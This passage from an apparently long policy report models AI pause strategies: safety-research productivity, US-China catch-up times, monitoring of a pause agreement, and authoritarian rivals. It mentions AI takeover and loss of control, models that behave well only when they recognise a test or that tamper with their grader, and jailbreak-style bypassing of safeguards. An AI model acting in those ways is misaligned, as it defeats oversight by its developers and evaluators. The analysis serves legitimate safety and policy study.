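Amodei's hope that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk is compatible with Lifland's view that making it very small takes many years. At the fitted productivity, two years of ordinary safety work reduce a 75 percent risk to 18 percent, which is a large drop but still far from very small. Getting to 5 percent takes almost four years. The risk never falls below about 2.7 percent, because even the fairly weak models that exist during the pause are slightly dangerous.

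The real disagreement is over Amodei's later essay, where he writes that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He says pessimists treat AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds, and answers that the odds depend on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models. This is a good reason to think effort matters, but it does not show how much risk a year of effort removes. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

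Lifland's colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) argue the other way, also briefly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they estimate that capping the compute for capability research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They consider this "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover" and want governments to use the year to set up something more lasting. *How hard a problem is alignment* surveys recent progress, compares the work done with the work that remains, and judges that researchers will very likely not finish in time, though this depends on how soon one expects powerful AI.

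In Gan's model, a fourfold difference in productivity is enough to produce the whole disagreement. Suppose the risk starts at 75 percent, the pause begins at the start of the takeoff, and labs move their research compute into safety. Cutting the risk to 10 percent then takes about 15 months at the fitted productivity, two and a half years at half that productivity, and nearly six years at a quarter of it. The starting risk also matters, and Amodei may well assume one lower than 75 percent. If it were 20 percent, two years of ordinary safety work at the fitted productivity would reduce it to 3 percent.

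Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives estimates that support Lifland's view. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 75 percent if hardly anyone tries to prevent it and at 7 percent under his most ambitious plan, which allows about ten years of slowdown. If time alone explained the difference, safety research would remove about 26 percent of the hazard each year, compared with 64 percent in Gan's calibration. But the ambitious plan also involves far more effort and political support, which would explain part of the reduction, so an ordinary year of research would remove less than 26 percent.

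### What would settle it

The most direct test would hold capability fixed and measure how fast safety improves. Researchers could run one model through a large set of tests that developers have never used in training, and count how often it attacks targets that nobody gave it or tampers with its grader. After six months of safety work, they would run the tests again. If safety productivity is at the fitted value, and test failures fall in proportion to real danger, a model that first failed 1,000 times should fail about 600 times. At a quarter of that productivity, it should fail about 880 times. Random variation alone would be too small to hide the difference between these two results.

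The assumption that a lower failure rate means less danger is the weak point. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Researchers may also fix the common, harmless faults first and leave the rare ones that could lead to a takeover. Safety research would then lower the failure rate but hardly reduce the danger.

Lifland would probably also want to know whether the results carry over to stronger models. Developers could test this by applying the previous generation's safety methods unchanged to each stronger model and measuring how much of the improvement remains. If nearly all of it remained across several generations, his case for many years would be weaker. If half of it disappeared each time, researchers would have to redo much of the work for every new model, and Amodei's year or two would look far too short.

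It would also help to know how much more compute or staff speeds up safety research. Gan's assumption that 11 times as much compute makes safety research only 2.2 times as productive is a guess. Anthropic's transfer of staff to alignment work could show the effect of adding people, if outside evaluators can see how the pace of results changes.

Finally, early progress during a pause may be a poor guide to later progress. Gan assumes that each month of ordinary work removes the same share of the danger, while Bostrom expects researchers to solve the easy problems first. If Bostrom is right, measurements from the first months would overstate how much risk a long pause would remove.

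These measurements wouldn't settle how large the risk is, and Lifland expects contested judgements about it to be unavoidable given the current state of the science. But the measurements could still guide a decision about how long to pause, because bad results would be informative even if good ones were not. If three months of work reduced failures by only 6 percent, which is what a quarter of the fitted productivity implies, a full year would probably remove less than a fifth of a 20 percent risk. A leader that had paused alone could then resume, having used only about a quarter of the time its rival needs to catch up.

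## Whether delay hands over the lead, and what an agreement changes

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted AI development, and several of the calculations so far use this estimate. The project starts from an American lead of four to eight months and adds time because diffusion would slow if American companies stopped. A four-month pause carries little risk for the leader if its rival needs twelve months to catch up, but a great deal if the rival needs only five.

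### How far behind China is

Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a public closed model first scored as high as a given open model on a common index. On 3 December the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the count rises by one each day because the model's score stays the same.

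An average over many releases is steadier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

The gap is wider in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it was four months behind on short tasks that each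 test a single skill, but nearly seven months behind on multi-step simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the test. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, used a broad set of benchmarks and put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. AISI put the same model five months behind on its short hacking tasks. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3 was about three months behind at its release. But Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a British and American test of hacking ability, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

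Open models also trail by less on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

All these figures compare public models, but a pause would begin from companies' internal models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose American companies use a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and Chinese companies for one month. A measured gap of four months would then be a real gap of six. But theft could shrink the gap. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against state hackers, so China might obtain a powerful model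 soon after an American company builds it.

Taken together, the measurements are compatible with the project's range of four to eight months, though Raschka's figure is lower and the private tests show a gap of eight months or more. But they measure the present gap, not the time it would take to catch up, which could be much longer or shorter.

### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models a rival that advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at a speed $a$. Diffusion closes a fixed share $\delta$ of the capability gap $G$ each month, so its total speed is

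$$a+\delta G$$

After the leader halts, each month of catching up leaves less to copy, until the rival has only its own research. The time it needs to draw level is

$$T=\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

If the rival was keeping pace before the halt, it was $G/(a+\delta G)$ months behind the leader. The ratio of the catch-up time to this lead depends only on the share of the rival's progress that came from diffusion. With no diffusion, the catch-up time equals the lead. If diffusion supplied 58 percent of the progress, catching up takes one and a half times as long as the lead, and if it supplied 80 percent, twice as long.

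Nobody has measured this share. Gan takes two estimates from the AI Futures Project, a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, and calculates the share that would make both true. In the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, that share is 81 percent. The twelve months are therefore an assumption of the model, and the 81 percent is how dependent on American work the rival must be for it to hold.

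Other measurements of the lead would change the answer considerably. If the lead is only three months and the rival relies on diffusion for 80 percent of its progress, the rival catches up in six months. With the same lead, catching up would take a year only if diffusion supplied about 98 percent of the rival's progress, which is hard to believe of companies that train their own large models and publish original research.

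Twelve months may be too long even if the lead is six months. In Gan's calibration, the rival does its own research as fast as the leader would with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Parrack estimates that the US has nine times as much AI compute as China, which would give China about 11 percent of the US total. Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles research speed, so a rival with a ninth of the compute, used in the same way, would do its own research at a third of the leader's speed. In the model, a rival at 27 percent of the leader's speed catches up in 9.1 months and one at 42 percent in 7.6 months, so China would take around eight and a half.

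A rival with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to close its six-month lag, even without diffusion, because the number of chips has grown since the leader made the same progress.

The leader can lengthen the catch-up time by giving its rival less to copy or less compute. In Gan's model, the leader can pause for at most 12 months without losing its lead. Halving the rate of diffusion raises that limit to 15.2 months, while halving the growth of the rival's research capacity raises it to 13.4. Better protection against theft and distillation would therefore help more than slower growth in China's compute, at least if diffusion is as important as the calibration implies. If China does more of its own research than that, export controls matter more. The AI Futures Project says that a leader that slows down while rapidly improving its security might have a larger lead over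 China when it reaches superhuman capability than one that races with poor security.

*America First* considers whether the US could slow AI alone, arguing that no other country can produce a frontier model. In Gan's model it could, within limits. A leader that slows without halting stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as its rival's own research. With the calibrated rival, this takes only 0.86 percent of the leader's compute, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But the lead becomes very small. At 5 percent of compute, the rival's catch-up time falls to as little as 4.5 months during the takeoff, so the leader could not halt for long in an emergency.

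Uncertainty about the catch-up time quickly raises the chance of being overtaken above the base case's 6 percent. Suppose a government thinks China would need six to twelve months, with every length equally likely. A three-month pause would be safe, but an eight-month pause would have a one in three chance of letting China draw level. The handover probability is lower, because drawing level with a halted leader is easier than reaching decisive AI first. In Gan's calibration, a rival that has caught up has nothing left to copy and does research at only 13 percent of the leader's speed, so a leader that restarted promptly would soon be ahead again. The handover probability approaches the chance of being overtaken only if the rival has much more compute than Gan assumes, or could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

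### The risk from two countries at once

A leader that pauses can make its own AI safer, but its rival's AI can also escape control. Gan applies the hazard model from the previous section to both countries and assumes that the rival gains safety knowledge at half the leader's full-speed rate. The next table gives the probability that either country causes a catastrophe. Its two columns differ in what happens after the first country finishes the takeoff.

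| Policy | Risk if the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere | Risk if both countries finish their own takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for a year and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Leader pauses for a year and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader uses 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
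| Leader keeps its monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Leader lets only older models help with AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Both pause for two years and continue safety research | 6.7% | 79% |

In the first column, a one-year pause by the leader removes nearly two thirds of the risk if the leader spends the time on safety. A one-year pause by both countries is hardly better, leaving the risk at 27 percent. In this model, an agreement is valuable because it allows a longer pause. A leader that paused alone for more than a year would be overtaken, but if both countries pause, the risk falls to 6.7 percent after two years and 2.3 percent after three.

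These low figures depend on Gan's stated assumption that the winner can end the danger from its rival's AI, for instance by some defensive intervention. If the winner can't, the rival goes through its own dangerous takeoff, and a unilateral pause lowers the total risk only from 99 to 94 percent. The risk then depends mostly on what the rival knows about safety. If the rival learns as fast as the leader does at full speed, the risk after the leader's pause falls to 62 percent. If it learns at half that rate but also adopts half of the leader's findings, the risk is 47 percent. A leader that cannot stop its rival therefore has a strong reason to publish its safety research.

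The results also depend on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasts three years at full speed instead of 18 months, racing carries an 87 percent risk. The best unilateral pause lowers this to 49 percent, and a two-year joint pause lowers it to 26 percent. These figures assume that the winner ends the danger.

With a rival racing, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent and the ban on newer models raises it to 87, even though, ignoring the rival, they lower the leader's own risk from 75 percent to 65 and 68 respectively. Both rules barely slow the early takeoff, when models are fairly safe. Most of the delay comes near the end, which gives the rival time to bring its most dangerous models into operation. If the leader races too, it finishes before the rival gets that far, so the rival accounts for only 13 of the 80 percentage points of risk, compared with 47 of the 97 under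 the ceiling.

This result counts against the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late, which rests on much the same reasoning as the surgical pause. Gan's calculation adds the risk of spending the extra time alongside a rival whose AI is equally strong and less safe. But Gan's ceiling stays fixed whatever the rival does, whereas the project would relax the American limit if China sped up, and have the US accelerate again before China took the lead. A limit that adjusted this way should raise global risk by less, provided the US government knew how advanced China's AI was.

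### Why an agreement runs out of time

If both countries stop, the gap between them stays the same, but each could advance in secret. Gan models the choice with four payoffs. In the main example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race 1.0. A country that advances secretly without being caught receives 3.2, while one that waits as its rival advances receives 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race.

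Suppose that inspectors would find evidence of a secret programme at an average rate of $m$ times a month, and that this costs each country $27m$. The other side has $w$ months in which a discovery still comes in time, and the chance of one in that period is $1-e^{-mw}$. A country that discovers cheating restarts its own programme, and both fall back to the race payoff of 1.0. Cheating does not pay if

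$$e^{-mw}\times 3.2+\left(1-e^{-mw}\right)\times 1.0\;\leq\;2.5$$

which requires $m$ to be at least $0.383/w$. Less time to respond therefore means more monitoring. But each country gains only 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race, so neither will accept an $m$ above $1.5/27$, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if $w$ is at least 6.9 months.

When the follower is the one that cheats, $w$ is the time it needs to catch up, which shrinks during the pause. Both countries' models stay the same but their chip stocks keep growing, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and takes less time to reach the leader's level.

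| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time in months | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. They would stop cooperating after month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, they would cooperate until month 31.8, when too little of the example's three-year pause would remain for a cheater to catch up. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would never start. If a country needed a month to restart its programme after discovering cheating, cooperation would end at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9.

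The agreement also lasts longer, until month 25.5, if it obliges the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. This requirement makes the joint pause safer and so worth more to both countries. They are then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for inspectors.

Growing compute shortens the catch-up time, so limiting new chips should help a great deal. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months. If it doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9, and if it did not grow, the catch-up time would stay at twelve months. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which tracks chips from the factory onward, would therefore protect a long pause better than an agreement that only halts research.

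### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs as an illustration and says that no evidence shows how much each country values survival and control. Changing the payoffs greatly changes when cooperation is possible. In the main example, a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 80 percent in the physical model. With the physical model's risks, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that a leader who discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, and the follower would know this. The threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race easier to survive. If the leader's risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, both countries gain so little from the pause that cooperation ends almost as soon as it begins.

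The monitoring in the example would also worry most defence ministries. At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Even with the most monitoring that both countries would pay for, a cheater would have a 51 percent chance of success. A government that feared even one successful breakout would demand much more monitoring, and at these prices the other country would refuse to share the cost.

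However, a successful breakout may achieve less than the payoffs imply. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader pauses for all 36 months without noticing, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen models. The leader then restarts and still finishes the takeoff first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. Cheating is worth 3.2 only if the follower can use its temporary lead before then, perhaps for a cyberattack or to extract concessions.

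Agreements are harder to sustain between countries with similar amounts of compute. Deterring a follower that has as much compute as the leader and catches up in 4.4 months takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and at the standard price of monitoring neither country would start cooperating. At half that price they could, because cooperation would then require a catch-up time of only 3.5 months. If China had a ninth of America's compute, it would take about eight and a half months to catch up in the model, and at the standard price it would stop cooperating somewhere between month 2.5 and month 8. The US would therefore find an agreement easier to sustain while its lead in compute is large, although China has more reason to sign as its position improves.

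Even when the conditions for cooperation hold, both countries will race if each expects the other to. Monitoring can make trust reasonable, but one country has to cooperate first.

### A leader that stops without a treaty

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two profit-seeking developers might restrain themselves without a treaty or inspectors. In their setup, each firm can see the other's progress, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the US and China.

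In the cooperative outcome, the leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold from the first section, then stops until either the threshold or its rival catches up. The rival advances at full speed while it is behind, because its progress adds no danger until it passes the leader. Once they are level, the next step by either would increase the danger to both. If they are not too far above the threshold, both wait for it to reach them and then advance together at its speed, $g$.

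Two level firms prefer this to a permanent race if the danger is high enough. Let a firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ as it advances at full speed and fall at rate $\beta$ as its rival does. If they race together, their profits grow at $\alpha-\beta$, and if they keep to the speed of safety research, at $g(\alpha-\beta)$. Starting from the threshold, pacing together is better when racing carries an average disaster rate of at least

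$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

For example, if racing would raise profits by 20 percent a year and safety research moves at a quarter of full speed, pacing lowers the firms' profit growth by 15 percentage points a year. The firms prefer pacing if racing carries a disaster rate above 15 percent a year. Near this level, they may still race if each expects the other to, and only a considerably higher disaster rate rules out a race. Pacing is also more attractive when safety research is faster or the firms are more patient.

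In this model, a leader can pause alone without permanently losing its position, because a rival that catches up has its own reasons to stop. The rival Gan describes keeps going. Which account is closer to the truth depends largely on how dangerous the rival thinks AI is. If China's leaders believed that the next step carried a serious risk of disaster for China, they might join a pause that the US had begun alone once they caught up. Gao Wen's remark that development is paramount suggests that they don't yet believe this.

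Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model also has no outright winner. The firms compete for profits that continue for as long as they avoid disaster. If decisive AI is one step away, a rival that has just caught up has far more to gain by taking that step than it would in an ordinary market. The model also treats the rival's weaker AI systems as harmless, whereas in Gan's model they can cause a catastrophe. For both reasons, Fudenberg and Koh's model is a better guide to early competition between OpenAI and Anthropic than to competition between the US and China when decisive AI is close.

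Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them. The longer the delay before release, the larger the lead a firm can build before anyone responds. The stronger models that companies keep to themselves therefore make restraint harder to sustain, and they also make the gap harder to measure.

### What inspectors could check

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that existing methods could make an unapproved training run very hard to conceal. Inspectors would combine digital records with visits to labs and data centres, where they could examine hardware and question employees. This could work well for large, known sites, but it offers less protection against chips that a country never declared, which the AI Futures Project calls dark compute.

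Developing monitoring devices for data-centre networks now would make a later agreement much cheaper. The AI Futures Project thinks that if governments agreed to a sudden pause without them, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips so that the other could be sure they were idle. With the devices, companies could keep serving customers while inspectors confirmed that the chips were only running existing models. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation by about a year.

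IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the American government's AI dialogue with China for this purpose. The two countries would draw up guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify that each follows them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks they could also hold exchanges on testing. For several years, China has required companies to register and test their models, which Carnegie thinks has not dramatically slowed innovation. Carnegie also thinks advances in AI safety could come from Chinese researchers as easily as from American ones. Such exchanges would address the weakness in Gan's second column, where the danger remains high because the rival learns less about safety.

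### What the United States and China have agreed

Before the US and Chinese leaders met in September 2026, the Center for American Progress urged them to use the meeting to gain time for AI control to catch up with AI capability. The US announced a more modest result, a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could stop either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not reveal a secret training programme.

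Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement.

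None of these reported commitments limits training or capability research, or gives inspectors access to a data centre. An American pause now would therefore be unilateral, and the US would have to end it before China caught up. The dialogue could change this if it produced a way to check compliance, though Gan's model suggests negotiators should not take too long. China's compute is growing, and the closer it comes to America's, the more monitoring an agreement will need from its first day.

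## How much worse a less cautious or authoritarian leader would be

The harm from a handover depends on how likely the rival is to lose control of its AI and how good the future would be if it kept control. The base case assumes a 30 percent chance that the rival loses control and, if it doesn't, a future half as valuable as one in which the leader succeeds. A rival can do badly on one measure and well on the other. A careless American company may be more likely to build AI that escapes control, but if the AI stays under control, the result is probably about as good as if the present leader had won. An authoritarian state may be as careful as anyone but use the AI it controls to rule forever.

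The table compares three hypothetical rivals with a leader that has paused and now faces the base case's 17 percent risk. Losses are in percentage points, where 100 is the value of a future in which the leader succeeds.

| Rival | Misalignment risk | Value of its success | Loss from greater misalignment risk | Loss from how it uses AI | Break-even handover probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless domestic company | 45% | 0.95 | 28 | 3 | 10% |
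| Careful authoritarian state | 17% | 0.5 | 0 | 42 | 7% |
| Careless authoritarian state | 45% | 0.5 | 28 | 28 | 5% |

The careless state is the worst rival overall, but it loses less in the table's fifth column than the careful one because it less often has obedient AI to misuse. If the rival's success is worth half as much as the leader's, raising the rival's misalignment risk from 20 to 60 percent lowers the break-even probability only from 7 to 5 percent. If the rival's success is worth as much as the leader's, the same increase lowers the break-even probability from 100 to 7 percent. Safety practices are therefore almost all that matters about a domestic rival, while for China, how its government would use AI matters more.

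### How careful Chinese developers and officials are

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning in September that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. But in the same essay, Amodei describes the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident and milder ones at Anthropic, so American companies have not prevented these risks very well.

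Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, offers more specific evidence. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had disclosed tests of whether its models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants tighter export controls against them, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason.

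However, these tests measure misuse. A model that helps a criminal is obeying its user, and a model that refuses may still have aims its developers never intended. The figures suggest that Chinese labs put less work into safety, but they are weak evidence about the chance of losing control. The essay *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* found no good evidence that Chinese models are better at deception. In one test of open models, China's GLM-5 had a deception rate of 14.5 percent, compared with 47 and 59 percent for two OpenAI models. This comparison is not very informative either, because the OpenAI models were much weaker than the company's best.

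Chinese officials take loss of control seriously, at least in writing. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers warn about. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), China published a safety framework covering loss of control in 2024, developed it further in 2025, and is now writing rules meant to keep users in charge of what AI agents do. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime.

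That last fear could make China more careful. The essay comparing the two countries argues that a party preoccupied with keeping power has a selfish reason to stop any AI system it can't control, and that the Chinese government already supervises AI development closely. But the essay also cites Chernobyl as a warning that officials under pressure to win may ignore a fault or fix it superficially because nobody wants to report it. The state would probably punish an employee who went public. The threat the party fears might also just be AI that helps people criticise the government, which has nothing to do with misalignment.

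Beijing has rejected American proposals to slow down. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia calls China "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the calls to a desire for market dominance, while accepting that some safety concerns are legitimate. But a country that is behind, even one with careful engineers, has an obvious reason to reject a slowdown proposed by the country ahead. The American government has taken much the same position as Beijing. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" and that Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy".

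China has sometimes accepted slower AI progress for reasons other than safety. It has refused Nvidia's H200 chips even though Washington now allows their sale, apparently to protect its own chip industry, and it has publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI. These decisions make an all-out Chinese race less likely.

On this evidence, a Chinese leader would probably take somewhat more risk than an American one. The base case's figures of 30 percent for the rival and 20 percent for the leader are consistent with this, but so are many other figures. There are also possible rivals besides China. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them led by people who dismissed safety concerns. If several of these projects could build dangerous AI, the least careful one might determine the risk for everyone.

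### Why an authoritarian victory could be much worse

Governments have always needed people to carry out repression, and people sometimes refuse. Anthropic argues that AI could remove this limit. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications, and stronger AI would make such a system cheaper and more pervasive.

In January 2026, Amodei described what the most complete version might look like. AI could read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. It could learn enough about each citizen over the years to shape their opinions, and it could control millions of armed drones that never refuse an order. Regimes often fall because soldiers change sides or officials stop cooperating, and a regime that no longer needed either might last indefinitely. Its rulers' values could stay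 in force long after they died.

Amodei also expects a large lead to bring military dominance. He thinks nuclear deterrence might not prevent this, because powerful AI might find and attack submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. Democracies could develop defences, but he thinks they would need AI about as strong as the attacker's to do so. A country in front could also use its AI to build the next generation sooner, so others might never catch up. Even if neither bloc could conquer the other, each could still oppress its own people.

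### Whether a lead would bring that much power

For all this to happen, a lead in AI has to give China military dominance, China has to use it to control other countries, and that control has to last. Suppose a lasting worldwide tyranny is as bad as losing control of AI, and any other Chinese success is as good as an American one. If each step has an even chance, given the ones before it, the probability of tyranny is one in eight. The value of a Chinese success is then 0.875, and the break-even handover probability rises from 6 to 14 percent. For the value to fall to the base case's 0.5, each step would have to be about 80 percent likely.

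The first step depends on whether AI can give a state a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats this as a premise that needs its own defence, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* warns that American strategy may rely too heavily on that premise. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could preserve nuclear deterrence even against superintelligence.

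Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei doesn't say which capabilities China would lead in, by how much, or for how long. A model that scores higher on a test cannot produce drones by itself. Someone has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the soldiers and maintain the supply lines. Bauschard would worry about a specific gap, such as China being able to launch cyberattacks on American infrastructure that the US could neither detect nor recover from.

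Anthropic answers that a government could deploy new capabilities in weeks. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He studied more than ten technologies with many uses, such as electricity, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly by improving communications, transport and logistics. Ding also thinks China is worse than the US at putting inventions to use. Chinese companies adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

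Ding's evidence comes from technologies that could not help spread themselves. AI can write software and may soon design factories, so its effects could come much faster. One reader complained that Ding hardly considers this. Hacking is the clearest exception to his argument, because an attacker can use a new model as soon as it works. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with Anthropic's Mythos Preview than in all of 2025, but Ding points out that the model helped the defender in that case.

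The second step is also uncertain. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei, argues that an authoritarian government isn't necessarily aggressive, and quotes his concession that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. If China used AI only to control its own population, that would be terrible for about a sixth of humanity and much less harmful to everyone else. This repression might also happen whoever leads, since a government can probably automate it with the second-best models. Only the repression that a Chinese lead would add should therefore count against a pause.

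This argument has limits, because a government's intentions may change once it has overwhelming power. China could also influence other countries without invading them, by selling surveillance systems to their rulers. Ding doubts that this would lead to authoritarian rule around the world. He compares the fear to the earlier, mistaken belief that the internet would spread democracy everywhere.

### Power in the hands of the present leader

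A leader that keeps control of its AI could still misuse it, although this report has so far counted keeping control as a full success. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. Amodei shares some of this concern. In January, he ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies like his own further down. Because AI weapons and surveillance take so few people to operate, a government could use them to get around the checks that normally restrain it.

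If there is a one in five chance that the leader's success ends in a tyranny worth nothing, and the value of the rival's success is unchanged, a handover loses less. But a pause also gains less, because some of the futures it saves from disaster would end in tyranny anyway. The break-even handover probability therefore rises only from 6 to 8 percent. The leader's identity would be nearly irrelevant only to someone who thinks the American system is about as likely as the Chinese one to end in lasting tyranny.

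*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* comes close to this view. Its author would still slightly prefer an American victory but expects oligarchy in either case. The essay's evidence is mostly about how both governments behave today, including America's use of AI in war and its unequal distribution of wealth. Present behaviour is an incomplete guide to future behaviour, because elections and courts can still remove or restrain an American government. It is less clear whether they could do so after one group controlled superintelligence.

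### How restraint can move or concentrate power

Carlsmith supports slowing AI down when safety requires it, but thinks advocates have been too unwilling to admit that this could help authoritarian states. This could happen most simply if democracies regulate their own companies while other countries do not. Even an agreement that everyone observes could help authoritarian states, because someone has to decide when development may resume.

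Within one country, a company can show a regulator why its next model is safe without telling its competitors how it works. The US and China may not have a regulator they both trust. If American developers have to explain their methods to an international body with Chinese staff, the US government will assume that the methods reach Beijing. Those methods could then speed up a secret Chinese project, and the US would lose its lead in methods even though both countries had paused at the same time. An agreement with no way to approve new models would avoid this problem, but it would be hard to sustain and would delay safe AI as well as dangerous AI.

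Carlsmith worries even more about centralisation. A domestic regulator can oversee AI without owning any, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building them. Internationally, the body that approves a system is harder to separate from the countries that control it. Governments might merge their work into one project, or one country might build AI strong enough to impose limits on all the others. Either could leave a very small group in control of the technology. A company that drops out of the race alone does not create this problem, and one that only uses up its existing lead creates less of it. Extra time could also help countries build better checks on power, so Carlsmith thinks restraint could either increase or reduce the danger.

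Both effects lower the calculated value of a pause. Sharing methods raises the handover probability, and centralisation makes even a successful joint pause worth less, because the AI could stay under human control but serve only a few people.

### War over the lead

A state that expects its rival to win the AI race may attack first. Rendall and colleagues count war among the three dangers of such a race, along with being overtaken and losing control of AI. States have started wars before because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Fear of being overtaken could also lead otherwise responsible developers to cut corners on safety, and a country that is falling behind might let AI make decisions about nuclear launches to be sure it could still retaliate.

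An overwhelming American lead might therefore be dangerous in itself. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought US companies were close to AGI. If the risk of a ruinous war were 2 percentage points higher under continuing at full speed than under a pause, the break-even handover probability would rise from 6 to about 10 percent. But a pause could also cause a war, since the US might attack to avoid losing its lead.

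Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction have little reason to start a war over it, but also little reason to keep it under control. If they become convinced it is real, they may take more care but also fear their rival more.

### If alignment is hard for everyone

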